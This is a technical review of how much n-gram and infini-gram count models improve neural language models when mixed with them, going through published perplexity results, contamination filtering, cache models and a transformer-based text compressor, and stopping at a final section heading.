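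The maximum-entropy model and the random forest use much the same short sequences as the 5-gram model, so their predictions overlap with those of the 5-gram model. The feedforward network shares evidence between similar words, so it makes different errors. A small gain from interpolation can therefore mean either that a model is excellent or that it resembles the 5-gram model.

The averaging control gives similar results here and on newspaper text. A single recurrent network had a perplexity of 124.7 alone and 105.7 with the 5-gram model. Averaging more than 20 recurrent networks with different sizes and random starting weights lowered perplexity to 102.1 without the 5-gram model and 95.5 with it. Adding the 5-gram model gained 0.165 nats for the single network and 0.067 nats for the average.

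When Mikolov and colleagues mixed all 13 of their models, perplexity fell to 83.5 and the plain 5-gram model received a weight of zero. A second version, which also counted recent words in the test text, received 0.08. It made the plain model redundant because it included the same counts. The weights were fitted on the evaluation text, so 83.5 is slightly optimistic.

Goodman had found that many refinements of n-gram models lose their advantage as training text grows, but the gain from adding a recurrent network increased. With 223,000 training words, adding the network lowered a 5-gram model's perplexity from 415 to 333, a 20% reduction. With 37 million words, perplexity fell from 212 to 133, a 37% reduction. These figures measure what the network adds to the n-gram model, the reverse of the gain discussed so far. The 5-gram model still helped a recurrent network slightly at 37 million words,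 lowering its word error rate on development data from 10.5% to 10.2%.

In another test in the 2010 paper, on recorded meetings, the models learned from different text. The networks trained on 5.4 million words of transcribed speech, while the backoff model trained on well over a billion words from many sources. One network had a word error rate of 24.2% and the backoff model 24.1%, but together they reached 23.3%. As with Chelba's larger trigram, some of that improvement may come from the extra text.

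### A billion words of news

In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, all the models trained on the same 0.8 billion words, with a vocabulary of 793,471. The 5-gram Kneser-Ney model had a perplexity of 67.6, and the best neural network had 51.3. A mixture of all the models reached 43.8, which is 35% below the 5-gram baseline but only 15% below the best network.

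The weights show how little of the mixture came from that baseline:

| Model | Perplexity alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 1,024 units | 51.3 | 0.61 |
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network, 512 units | 54.5 | 0.13 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network, 256 units | 58.3 | 0.00 |
| Maximum-entropy 4-gram | 101.3 | 0.00 |

Stupid Backoff is a count-based model that uses undiscounted relative frequencies and applies one fixed penalty whenever it falls back to a shorter context. The two 5-gram models together received 26% of the weight, so Kneser-Ney's small share does not show that n-gram counts were nearly useless.

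The 15% reduction can't be attributed to n-grams alone either, because some of it came from the second network, and the paper reports no mixture of one network with one n-gram model. Each network was also already a hybrid, running alongside a maximum-entropy model with 9-gram features that gave it direct access to particular word sequences. The count-based models still received a quarter of the weight.

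Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained much stronger networks on the same benchmark. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks whose learned gates control what they keep from one word to the next. Their best single LSTM scored 30.0, better than the score of about 42 reached by earlier systems that combined a recurrent network with the Kneser-Ney model.

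An equal-weight average of the paper's ten best LSTMs scored 26.3, and adding the Kneser-Ney model lowered this to 25.3. If all eleven models were weighted equally, λ was about 0.09. With optimal weights, adding the Kneser-Ney model lowered the score from 26.1 to 25.1, a reduction of 3.8%. The paper's discussion gives the improvement as 1.2 points, slightly more than its results table supports, and calls the gains from mixing "rather marginal".

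Jozefowicz and colleagues note that most earlier neural models had to be combined with an n-gram model or given n-grams as extra input, because they could output only a few thousand words. An n-gram model could then improve predictions just by covering the rest of the vocabulary. Their LSTMs covered the full vocabulary, which removed one source of the earlier gains.

The ten LSTMs gained considerably more from a sparse non-negative matrix model than from the Kneser-Ney model. The matrix model uses skip-grams (word sequences with gaps) as well as ordinary n-grams. Mixing it with the LSTMs lowered perplexity to 23.7, about 9% below the best average of LSTMs alone. The Kneser-Ney result is therefore not an upper limit on what word-sequence statistics could add to these networks.

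### Small gains in the transformer era

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, tested n-gram models as a simpler alternative to the similarity-based memory they introduced. Their network, a transformer with 247 million parameters, was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles containing 103 million tokens, and had a validation perplexity of 17.96. Mixing in n-gram models lowered this by about 0.2, or 1.1%. Mixing in the similarity-based memory, which stored the network's own training text, at a weight of 0.25 lowered it by 1.9, or 10.6%.

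So the training text still contained information that could improve the transformer's predictions, but matching a few words captured very little of it. One of their examples comes from an article about a touring rugby team that made "a significant impact on the" development of the sport. In the training text, "impact on the" precedes many different words, such as "game" and "district". A 4-gram model uses only those three words as context, so it spreads its probability over all the words that followed them. The memory retrieved a passage about the same team's captain and gave "development" a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.124 from the transformer.

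Khandelwal and colleagues also mixed their transformer with a second one that had memorised the training text. They trained the second without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so discourages memorisation, until it predicted every token of that text almost perfectly. Its perplexity on validation text was 28.59, and mixing it in lowered the first transformer's perplexity by only 0.1. The memorised text was of little use without a way to identify which parts applied to a new passage.

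Another small figure comes from a study of human reading, *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021) tested whether common word pairs and triples speed up reading even when the full context makes two words equally likely. They first had to check that their language model captured those statistics. The model was an LSTM from Jozefowicz and colleagues, already mixed with a 5-gram model. It was trained on the One Billion Word corpus and tested on the Dundee corpus of British newspaper editorials.

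The base model's perplexity was about 73.3. Log-linear mixing with a bigram model (share 0.07) or a trigram model (share 0.08) lowered this to about 72, and mixing with single-word frequencies (share 0.02) lowered it to about 73. Ordinary linear mixing brought no improvement, which is unsurprising because the weight on the 5-gram model already minimised perplexity on the Dundee corpus, and a trigram model from the same text makes similar predictions.

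The improvement from log-linear mixing may not come entirely from the counts. Raising the base model's probabilities to the power 0.92 also makes them less extreme, which can help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar text. Goodkind and Bicknell leave the cause open. For the word being read, their reading-time data implied much larger shares, 0.39 for bigrams and 0.44 for trigrams. These shares would have raised the model's perplexity to about 90. They took this as evidence that readers respond to local word statistics more strongly than good prediction requires.

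### What the shrinking gain supports

The table below compares a strong network, or an average of networks, from each study that reported results both with and without the n-gram model. It leaves out the reading-time study, whose base model already contained an n-gram model.

| Test text | Training words | Neural model | Perplexity alone | Mixture perplexity | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
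| Brown, 2003 | 0.8 million | Feedforward | 276 | 252 | 0.091 |
| Newspaper text, 2010 | 6.4 million | Recurrent | 171 | 152 | 0.118 |
| Switchboard, 2011 | 4 million | Recurrent | 77.5 | 72.5 | 0.067 |
| Penn Treebank, 2011 | 0.93 million | Recurrent | 123 | 106 | 0.149 |
| Penn Treebank, 2011 | 0.93 million | Over 20 recurrent | 102.1 | 95.5 | 0.067 |
| One Billion Word, 2016 | 0.8 billion | Ten LSTMs | 26.1 | 25.1 | 0.039 |
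| WikiText-103, 2019 | 103 million | Transformer | 17.96 | about 17.8 | 0.011 |

The recurrent networks of 2010 and 2011 mostly gained more from interpolation than the feedforward network of 2003 did. The gain clearly fell later, but several things changed along with the networks. It was 0.149 nats for a single network on Penn Treebank and 0.039 for ten networks on the One Billion Word test. The difference is large partly because of the number of networks, since averaging networks on Penn Treebank had already reduced the 5-gram model's contribution to 0.067.

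The test material changed too. The One Billion Word Benchmark consists of shuffled sentences with duplicates removed. Removing duplicates shrank the text from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion and probably made n-gram counts less useful, because it took out exact repetitions. Shuffling tended to favor n-gram models, since a network could no longer benefit from earlier sentences. WikiText-103 consists of whole articles, and the transformer could use up to 2,560 tokens before the stretch it was scoring, while a 5-gram model uses four.

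Comparisons within a single paper avoid most of these problems. With the corpus and n-gram model unchanged, the gain on newspaper text and Switchboard generally fell as the network improved. The results on Brown and Penn Treebank are less regular, but the strongest single network still gained least. This is reasonable evidence that better networks left fewer errors for a smoothed, short-context model to correct. These comparisons can't determine how the networks did so. A network might give "Tuesday" a good probability after "party on" because its parameters encode how often that phrase occurred, or because it has learned from similar phrases, and the mixture's perplexity would be the same in both cases.

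A gain of 1% from a 5-gram model is also weak evidence about how much other kinds of count would help. The n-gram models in these experiments hardly changed while the networks became far stronger. Networks that gained little from these n-gram models gained much more from skip-grams or a similarity-based memory. *Infini-gram* reports a much larger gain for Llama-2 70B, using matches of any length in a far larger corpus.

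## Longest-match counts over trillions of tokens: infini-gram

The smoothed n-gram models that hardly helped transformers used at most four words of context and a comparatively small corpus. *Infini-gram* uses an ∞-gram model, which has no fixed n, and in the mixing experiments takes its counts from as many as 1.8 trillion tokens. For each prediction, the model uses the longest suffix of the context that appears verbatim in the reference corpus.

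### Finding the longest match

The model starts with the whole context and drops tokens from the left until the remaining sequence occurs at least once in the corpus. It then divides counts as any n-gram model does:

$$P_\infty(w \mid c) = \frac{C(s\,w)}{C(s)}$$

Here *s* is the longest suffix of the context *c* for which C(s) is above zero. The effective n is one plus the number of tokens in *s*, so it changes from one prediction to the next. If the last token of the context does not occur in the corpus, *s* is empty, C(s) is the size of the corpus, and the estimate is the relative frequency of *w*.

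A corpus of four short documents is enough to work this out by hand:

- we held a party on Friday
- they held a party on Friday
- the office party on Monday was quiet
- the meeting on Tuesday was long

| Context | Longest match | Occurrences | Effective n | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she held a party on | held a party on | 2 | 5 | Friday 1 |
| an expensive party on | party on | 3 | 3 | Friday 2/3, Monday 1/3 |
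| the conference on | on | 4 | 2 | Friday 1/2, Monday 1/4, Tuesday 1/4 |

After "she held a party on", the ∞-gram gives all the probability to a single token, so the estimate is sparse. It would be equally sparse if "held a party on" had occurred only once, because the ∞-gram does no smoothing.

For any context, the estimated probabilities of all candidate words add up to one. The match depends only on the context, so every candidate has the same denominator, and exactly one token follows each occurrence of the match (a marker between documents follows the last word of each). Ordinary backoff shortens the context separately for each candidate with a zero count. After "she held a party on", it would give "Friday" 2/2 from the full match, "Monday" 1/3 from "party on" and "Tuesday" 1/4 from "on". These three alone add up to 1.58, which is why backoff models have to discount their counts.

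The ∞-gram avoids discounting but gives many words no probability. If the longest matching context in the corpus is never followed by "Tuesday", the ∞-gram assigns "Tuesday" a probability of zero, even if "on Tuesday" appears elsewhere in the corpus. Its perplexity would therefore be infinite on almost any text, and *Infini-gram* reports perplexity only for linear mixtures with a neural network.

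Long matches are common in a large corpus. The researchers took 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set and looked up their tokens in the Pile's 360-billion-token training set. The median effective n was 7 and the mean 9.1. More than half of the estimates were sparse.

### Counting with a suffix array

A conventional table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and tables grow almost exponentially with n. Infini-gram stores no counts. It keeps the text itself and a suffix array, which is a sorted list of all the positions in the text. "Suffix" here means everything from a given position to the end of the corpus. The list puts the positions in the alphabetical order of these suffixes. The paper illustrates this with the string "aabaca":

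| Place in the list | Position in the string | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca |
| 3 | 1 | abaca |
| 4 | 3 | aca |
| 5 | 2 | baca |
| 6 | 4 | ca |

Sorting puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The entries that start with "a" fill places 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only the entry in place 3 starts with "ab", so the estimated probability of "b" after "a" is 1/4. The probabilities of "a", "c" and the end of the string are also 1/4 each.

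To count a sequence, the program needs to find only the first and last entries that begin with it. It finds each by binary search, which halves the list at every step, so searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. Jiacheng Liu, infini-gram's first author, writes in the project retrospective *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that the two searches take about 80 disk reads, most of which they share. Counting a sequence in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the sequence is. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the position, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama.

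Finding the longest match takes several counts, but far fewer when the program scores a document from beginning to end. If the longest match before "Friday" is "held a party on", the longest match after it can be at most "held a party on Friday", because anything longer would contain a longer match for the text before "Friday". The effective n therefore rises by at most one per token, and using this limit to skip counts cuts the average time per token on RedPajama from 135 to 20 milliseconds.

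### Separate weights for sparse estimates

*Infini-gram* uses two weights, λ₁ for sparse estimates and λ₂ for all others, because sparse estimates were right more often, about 75% of the time in the researchers' sample. It tunes both weights on the Pile's validation set.

A simplified case shows how accuracy determines the weight. Suppose a network always gives probability *p* to the token that a sparse estimate favours, and that this token turns out to be the actual one in a share *a* of cases. Setting the derivative of the average gain to zero gives

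$$\lambda_1 = \frac{a-p}{1-p} \qquad \text{if } a > p$$

and a weight of zero otherwise. With a = 0.75 and p = 0.6, the best weight is 0.375. The mixture then gives the favoured token 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.75, which is how often it is right, and the loss falls by an average of 0.05 nats. If the network had already given the token 0.75, the counts would add nothing. In this case, then, sparse estimates help only because the network is not confident enough about continuations that the corpus makes nearly certain.

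Non-sparse estimates spread their probability over several tokens and were less accurate, so the best weight for them is unlikely to be the same.

### Results on the Pile's test set

The experiments cover several families of neural language models. GPT-2 was trained on a private collection of web pages, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile. Meta has not disclosed the two trillion tokens it used to train Llama-2, but it trained the earlier LLaMA models on web crawls, Wikipedia and code, a mixture that RedPajama reproduces. The researchers split the test documents into overlapping windows of up to 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the previous one.

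| Network | Its training data | Reference corpus | Perplexity alone | Mixture perplexity | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | Web pages | Pile | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.521 |
| GPT-2 1.6B | Web pages | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.386 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Pile | Pile | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.266 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pile | Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.157 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pile | Pile | 7.77 | 6.76 | 0.139 |
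| GPT-J 6.7B | Pile | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.107 |
| Llama-2 7B | Undisclosed | Pile | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.142 |
| Llama-2 13B | Undisclosed | Pile | 5.43 | 4.76 | 0.132 |
| Llama-2 70B | Undisclosed | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.102 |
| Llama-2 13B | Undisclosed | Pile and RedPajama | 5.43 | 4.42 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2 70B | Undisclosed | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 0.163 |

Llama-2 uses a different tokenizer from the other networks, so its perplexities and gains per token are not directly comparable with theirs.

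Every network improved, and within each family larger networks gained less. With n-gram counts from both corpora, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 did better than the 70-billion-parameter version did alone. Even the smallest gain is about nine times the 0.011 nats that short n-grams added to a transformer on WikiText-103. However, the Pile also contains code, emails and legal documents, in which exact repetition is much more common than in Wikipedia articles.

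Training data made a large difference to the gain. GPT-2 1.6B and GPT-Neo 1.3B are about the same size, but GPT-2 gained 0.386 nats and GPT-Neo only 0.157. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-Neo had trained on the Pile. If so, roughly three-fifths of GPT-2's gain came from kinds of text it had seen too little of, and training on more of that text could have produced the same improvement. Training on the Pile also appears to have helped more than adding counts from it, since GPT-Neo alone has a lower perplexity (8.61) than GPT-2 with the counts (9.93). The two networks differ in other ways, so these comparisons are only approximate.

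The researchers conclude from this comparison that the ∞-gram helps most when its corpus differs from or complements the network's training data. They also note that GPT-Neo and GPT-J improved when interpolated with counts from a corpus they had already trained on, and describe this as a consistent advantage of adding the ∞-gram.

### Where the 73% comes from

The paper's largest reported reduction in perplexity from mixing, 73%, comes from a SILO model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested on one unusual kind of text. The introduction gives this figure in a sentence that also mentions networks as large as 70 billion parameters. The SILO models trained only on text with permissive licences. One version used public-domain text, a second added permissively licensed software, and a third also added text that requires attribution. The researchers tested all three on parts of the Pile, with counts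 from the Pile's training set. The table gives perplexity before and after mixing, with the gain in nats in brackets.

| SILO's training text | Wikipedia | Enron emails | NIH grant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 28.42 to 14.44 (0.68) | 15.71 to 4.85 (1.18) | 27.94 to 16.00 (0.56) |
| Software added | 20.02 to 11.84 (0.53) | 11.23 to 4.35 (0.95) | 19.12 to 12.39 (0.43) |
| Attribution text also added | 10.76 to 8.41 (0.25) | 11.52 to 4.44 (0.95) | 14.81 to 10.33 (0.36) |

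The headline result is a fall in perplexity from 15.71 to 4.85 on the emails. The paper calculates its percentage reductions from perplexity minus one, which falls here from 14.71 to 3.85, or 74%. Perplexity itself falls by 69%.

These results are also the paper's best evidence on the effect of training data, because the networks are the same size and are combined with the same counts. On Wikipedia, the gain from adding the counts fell from 0.68 to 0.25 nats as the network's training text became broader. Much of the gain for the network with the most restricted training text could therefore have come from ordinary training on suitable text.

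On the Enron emails, by contrast, broader training text reduced the gain from 1.18 to 0.95 nats and then no further. Pythia, a network of about the same size, had trained on the Pile's Enron emails but still had a perplexity of 6.9 on the test emails. The most restricted SILO network, which had seen little text resembling office email, reached 4.85 with the exact-match counts. Adding a similarity-based memory to Pythia lowered its validation perplexity on the emails from 7.58 to 4.99, but left it unchanged at 11.20 on the grant records. Emails quote and forward one another and repeat the same signatures and disclaimers, so a method that copies text exactly has an unusual advantage on them.

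*Infini-gram* also compares its gains on SILO with those from a similarity-based memory and finds that the ∞-gram does better in every case. On the Enron validation text, for instance, the memory lowered the most restricted network's perplexity from 19.56 to 8.56, while the ∞-gram lowered it to 6.31. But the memories held between 45 million and 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 360 billion for the ∞-gram, so the comparison does not show which method makes better use of the same text.

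### Overlap between the corpus and the test text

If a copy of a test document is in the reference corpus, the ∞-gram can predict it almost perfectly by copying. The researchers therefore filtered both reference corpora, the Pile's training set and RedPajama. They split each reference document into 13-grams and removed the document if at least 80% of them also occurred in the Pile's validation or test text. This removed 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million training documents (0.6%) and 0.08% of RedPajama's. In the Pile, the filter removed the largest shares from GitHub code (5.3%) and PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers (3.6%). It removed 2% of the Enron emails.

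The threshold removes whole copies but leaves a good deal of other overlap. Suppose a web page of 2,000 words includes a complete test article of 1,000 words. Only about half of the page's 13-word sequences occur in the test set, so the page stays in the corpus, and the ∞-gram can reproduce the article from it. The same applies to an email that quotes a test email in full and adds a reply of similar length. Near-copies can also remain. If a document differs from a test document at every tenth token, the two share no 13-token sequence, but the ∞-gram can still match up to nine tokens at a time.

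The paper's statistics also show that the filter removed 53,195 documents from C4, a part of RedPajama drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl, but none of the 476 million documents in RedPajama's own selection of Common Crawl pages. Differences in how the two collections were cleaned might explain this puzzling result, but it leaves some doubt about how well the filter worked on the largest part of the corpus.

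A stricter filter might not be better. The researchers ask whether an identical sentence is contamination or a quotation that real text would naturally contain. The text a language model handles in use will include well-known quotations and standard licences, so removing all of them from the corpus would make the counts look less helpful than they can be. The 80% rule is a defensible compromise, but some of the gains on the Pile must come from copying documents that overlap with the test text.

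### Corpus size and domain

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers repeatedly halved the amount of Pile text used for the counts, down to 1/256 of the full corpus, or about 1.4 billion tokens, and mixed each version with the three Llama-2 networks. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the corpus size, so each doubling added about the same amount, and it was still growing at the full 360 billion tokens. The exception was the grant records, where the ∞-gram did not help when the corpus was small.

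A second experiment counted n-grams only in the part of the Pile that came from the same source as the test text. Counts from the Enron emails alone, for example, improved predictions of Enron emails about as much as counts from the entire Pile. Almost all of the gain therefore came from in-domain text, which was a small part of the corpus in each case.

Halving the whole Pile at random also halves its Enron emails, so the steady growth with scale may come mostly from the added in-domain text. A trillion tokens are useful mainly because a corpus of that size probably includes text similar to the test data. The finding also makes the overlap more important, because quoted emails, forked code and reused boilerplate mostly come from the same source as the test document.

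### Articles newer than the corpus

The most direct check on copying uses text written after the corpora were compiled. The researchers used Llama-2 13B to score Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, taking n-gram counts from the Pile and RedPajama. They tried the mixture first with simple interpolation, then with a random forest that chose a weight for each token based on the lengths of the matching suffixes and how often each one occurred in the corpus. The percentages below again refer to perplexity minus one.

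| Articles from | Network alone | Simple mixture | Improvement | Network alone, forest test | Forest mixture | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.64 | 5.48 | 3% | 5.86 | 4.89 | 20% |
| May | 5.43 | 5.27 | 4% | 6.01 | 5.70 | 6% |
| June | 5.49 | 5.21 | 6% | 5.69 | 4.87 | 17% |
| July | 4.93 | 4.93 | 0% | 4.91 | 4.78 | 3% |
| August | 4.64 | 4.46 | 5% | 4.81 | 4.50 | 8% |

With simple interpolation, the gain was never more than 0.052 nats. The same network with counts from the same corpora gained 0.206 nats on the Pile's test set, about four times as much. Part of the difference may come from the kind of text, since the Pile also contains code and emails. But we would also expect this difference if much of the gain on the Pile depended on reference documents closely related to the test documents. Even the gains on new articles may include some copying, since a new article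 can reuse older sentences.

The random forest did better in every month, but how much better is uncertain. The two halves of the table give different baseline perplexities for the same network, 5.43 and 6.01 for the May articles, so the researchers can't have scored exactly the same text in the same way for both. Perhaps they trained the forest on some of the articles and tested it on the rest. For May, the mixture with the forest has a higher perplexity than the network alone in the simple test. Each percentage is a fair comparison with its own baseline, but the difference between 3% and 20% for April is not a reliable measure of the forest's contribution.

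The researchers ran this test to address the suspicion that their gains came from insufficient decontamination. It shows that some gain remains on new text, but that the gains on the Pile don't reliably predict its size.

### When the network trained on the same corpus

The results for GPT-Neo and GPT-J come closest to testing whether a network lacks statistics from its own training text. The counts came from the Pile, on which all four networks were trained, so the gain can't come from text outside their training data. If anything, the networks had a slight advantage, because they were also trained on the documents that the filter removed from the counts. Their gains still ranged from 0.107 to 0.266 nats.

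These networks are small, however. GPT-J gained from its own training corpus, and the much larger Llama-2 70B also gained, but no result in the paper shows a large network gaining from its own training corpus. RedPajama may overlap heavily with Llama-2's training data, because it imitates the training data of an earlier model, but nobody outside Meta can check how much. The gain more than halved between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. If the decline from GPT-Neo 1.3B to GPT-J continued, a network ten times larger than GPT-J would gain around 0.04 to 0.06 nats, though so few networks are a weak basis for a forecast.

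The experiments also lack some of the controls that made the older results informative. The paper gives no perplexity for a mixture with a 5-gram model from the same corpus, so the benefit of long matches is hard to separate from the benefit of more text. It also doesn't test a mixture of two networks, although in 2010 and 2011 averaging networks had helped about as much as adding a 5-gram model. Averaging GPT-J with a second network trained on the Pile would have shown how much of GPT-J's 0.107-nat improvement could be had without counts.

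The short windows may also have enlarged the gains a little. A network limited to 1,023 earlier tokens cannot use a name or phrase that last appeared 3,000 tokens before, but the counts may recover it from the corpus. With longer windows, the networks would probably have predicted some of this repeated text without the counts.

### Later work

The perplexity gains from mixing in ∞-gram counts were measured on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama-2, which were released between 2019 and 2023. Liu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, repeats the results table with the same networks and numbers.

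Most follow-up work has focused on searching training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses infini-gram's index to find passages of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. It finds the longest match from a given starting point with a single lookup, because the longest match in a sorted list is always next to where the search text would go. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the suffix array with a compressed index, which according to Liu needs about a twelfth of the storage. *Cascade* (2026) builds suffix arrays for training corpora on graphics processors. These tools make it easier to repeat the mixing experiments with newer networks, but they do not provide the results of those experiments.

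The most similar recent test uses a different kind of count. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) trained transformers with 60 million to about 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and took their n-gram counts from the same corpus. Their main method feeds the counts into the network's input, but for comparison they also mixed counts into the output of ordinary transformers, with a fixed weight of 0.1. Output mixing improved general predictions less than the main method did, but they still recommend it as an option when the network can't be retrained. Training a network of 190 million parameters with the mixture in place brought no further benefit.

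Magnusson and colleagues ran a matched test on newer data, but it can't confirm or refute infini-gram's gains. They counted sequences of up to six tokens and, to limit the size of their largest table, kept only contexts that occurred at least 265 times. An ∞-gram's longest match is often much rarer than that, since adding one more token of context brings its count to zero. The table therefore leaves out most of the long, rare sequences that distinguish the ∞-gram from older n-gram models.

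Liu's retrospective describes an experiment that would have come closer, though he presents it as an idea he never fully developed. He planned to give ∞-gram predictions to a network as an extra input, partly because the simple mixture had been "terrible" at generating text. The network was a one-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Dolma v1.7, an earlier edition of the same open corpus, and the ∞-gram counts came from Dolma v1.7 too.

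## Counts taken from the text being scored

An n-gram model can take its counts from the test text itself instead of a corpus collected in advance, provided it uses only the part that the program has already scored. Such a model, called a cache, starts empty and fills as scoring proceeds.

Interpolating with a cache tests how well the network uses repetition in the current text, rather than how much it has stored from its training corpus. Suppose an article mentions an invented firm, Harbottle and Finch, a dozen times, and no training corpus contains the name. Even a network that had stored every statistic of its training text could gain from a cache, if it gave "Finch" too little probability the second time "Harbottle and" appeared. A network that copied reliably from its context would gain nothing here, however little of its training corpus it had stored.

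The test is fair only if the program works in the right order. For each token, it

1. computes both models' distributions from the earlier tokens alone,
2. mixes them and records the probability of the actual token,
3. adds that token and its context to the counts.

The first time "Harbottle and Finch" appears, the cache has no count for the phrase and falls back on shorter contexts. If the program updated the counts before recording the probability, they would already include the phrase, and unsmoothed counts would give "Finch" a probability of 1. To save time, a program may score a whole block of text before adding any of it to the counts. The cache then misses repetitions within the block, but its counts never include text that hasn't been scored yet.

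A cache that runs over a whole test set can also include counts from text before the network's window. If the cache helps predict a phrase that last appeared in that earlier text, the gain reflects the window's length rather than a failure by the network to copy.

### A cache for a transformer

Khandelwal and colleagues tested a continuous cache on the same WikiText-103 transformer that gained little from short n-grams. The cache works like their similarity-based memory of the training text, except that its stored vectors come from earlier in the document being scored.

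| Model | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 17.96 | 18.65 |
| With continuous cache | 17.67 | 18.27 |
| With memory of the training text | 16.06 | 16.12 |
| With both | 15.81 | 15.79 |

The cache lowered test perplexity from 18.65 to 18.27, a gain of 0.021 nats. It gave the same gain when added to a system that already had the memory of the training text, so the benefits of the two hardly overlap. Looking up the training text did not make up for whatever the transformer failed to copy from earlier in the article.

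Continuous caches had helped LSTMs more than transformers, and Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this is because attention can learn to do the same kind of lookup. An attention layer compares a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions and takes most of its information from the closest matches. The cache makes much the same comparison outside the network. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, which can easily lose an unusual name from several hundred words back.

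They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their set-up, which gave the transformer a long context to copy from. The cache can only help with repetition that the transformer does not already use, so the small gain does not mean that Wikipedia articles contain little repetition.

### A compressor that counts as it goes

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a text compressor that pairs a transformer of 135 million parameters with an n-gram model of the file being compressed. The n-gram model starts empty, uses contexts of up to four tokens, and updates after every token. A context that has occurred n times gets a weight of n/(n + 5), and the remaining weight goes to the next shorter context, so the model gives a context little weight until it has occurred several times.

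One of the two ways Nacrith combines the models is a linear mixture that starts with a weight of 0.15 on the counts. After each token, the program raises the weight of whichever model gave that token the higher probability. The weight on the counts fell to nearly zero within a few dozen tokens, and Tacconelli concludes that the network consistently predicts better than the counts on all but trivial tokens.

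The vanishing weight is poor evidence that the counts had nothing to add, though that may be true. The program multiplies each model's weight by a power of the probability that the model gave the actual token. This rule finds the better single model, not the best mixture. In the invented four-token text used earlier to explain mixing, the counts give token B zero probability, so one update on B would set their weight to zero permanently, although the best fixed weight is about 0.44. Nacrith's counts are smoothed and never give a token zero probability, but they can lose their weight in the same way, more slowly.

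The other way is a switch. If the n-gram distribution has an entropy below 1.5 bits, meaning that the model is confident about the next token, the program uses the counts alone and does not run the network. Tacconelli measured the effect of adding each component in turn, in bits per byte:

| Configuration | First megabyte of enwik8 (Wikipedia) | *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* |
|---|---|---|
| Network with coarse rounding | 1.817 | 1.861 |
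| Finer rounding added | 1.300 | 1.358 |
| Small correction for each token added | 1.285 | 1.341 |
| N-gram model and switch added | 0.897 | 0.940 |

The n-gram model and the switch together cut the compressed size by 30%. The experiment adds both in a single step, so it does not measure the effect of linear mixing separately. Tacconelli attributes the whole improvement to the switch, because the mixture had already reduced to the network alone.

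The improvement is surprisingly large. On *Alice*, a 152,089-byte file, it is about 61,000 bits. Tacconelli estimates that a token averages three to five bytes, so the saving averages 1.2 to 2 bits per token, even counting the tokens the network still predicted. Yet in so short a text, the n-gram model rarely has enough data to make a confident prediction. Even if contexts of all four lengths have each occurred twice, always with the same next token, the formula leaves (5/7)⁴, or 26%, of the probability to single-token frequencies, which is far too much uncertainty to trigger the switch. The network should also predict many recent repetitions well from its own 2,048-token window. The result would need to be replicated before it could count as strong evidence that transformers make poor use of repetition.

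Both test texts were almost certainly in the network's training data as well. Nacrith compressed a government report published after the network's release to 0.723 bits per byte, while FineZip, another compressor, reached 0.977 with the same network. The two programs also differ in how they encode probabilities, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the counts either.

### Why a file that decodes needs valid probabilities

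Nacrith turns probabilities into a file by arithmetic coding. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into adjacent intervals, one for each token in the vocabulary, with widths equal to their probabilities. It keeps the interval of the actual token, divides that in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. The file is a number inside the final interval. A narrower interval takes more bits to specify, and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three bits.

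The decoder divides the range in the same way and finds the interval that contains the number. It does not yet have the token, so it must compute an interval for every token in the vocabulary from earlier text alone. After recovering the token, it updates its own n-gram counts, which keeps them identical to the encoder's.

This procedure works only if the encoder codes each token before counting it and the probabilities add up to no more than one. If the encoder counted a token first, the decoder could not reproduce the same intervals. If the probabilities added up to more than one, the intervals would overlap, and one number could stand for two different texts. Either error produces a file that does not decode correctly, no matter how small the file is.

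Finer rounding helps Nacrith because of the same constraint. Any probability given to unlikely tokens has to come from the likely ones, and the coder, which works in whole numbers, has to give each of its 49,152 tokens at least one slot. With 65,536 slots, these minimums took up 75% of the range, which added about two bits to the encoding of each confident prediction. With 16.8 million slots, they take up 0.3%.

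A perplexity calculation has no such safeguard. A program can compute it using only the probability of each actual token, so it may report an excellent score for numbers that are not a probability distribution.

### Impossible scores in Parameter Golf

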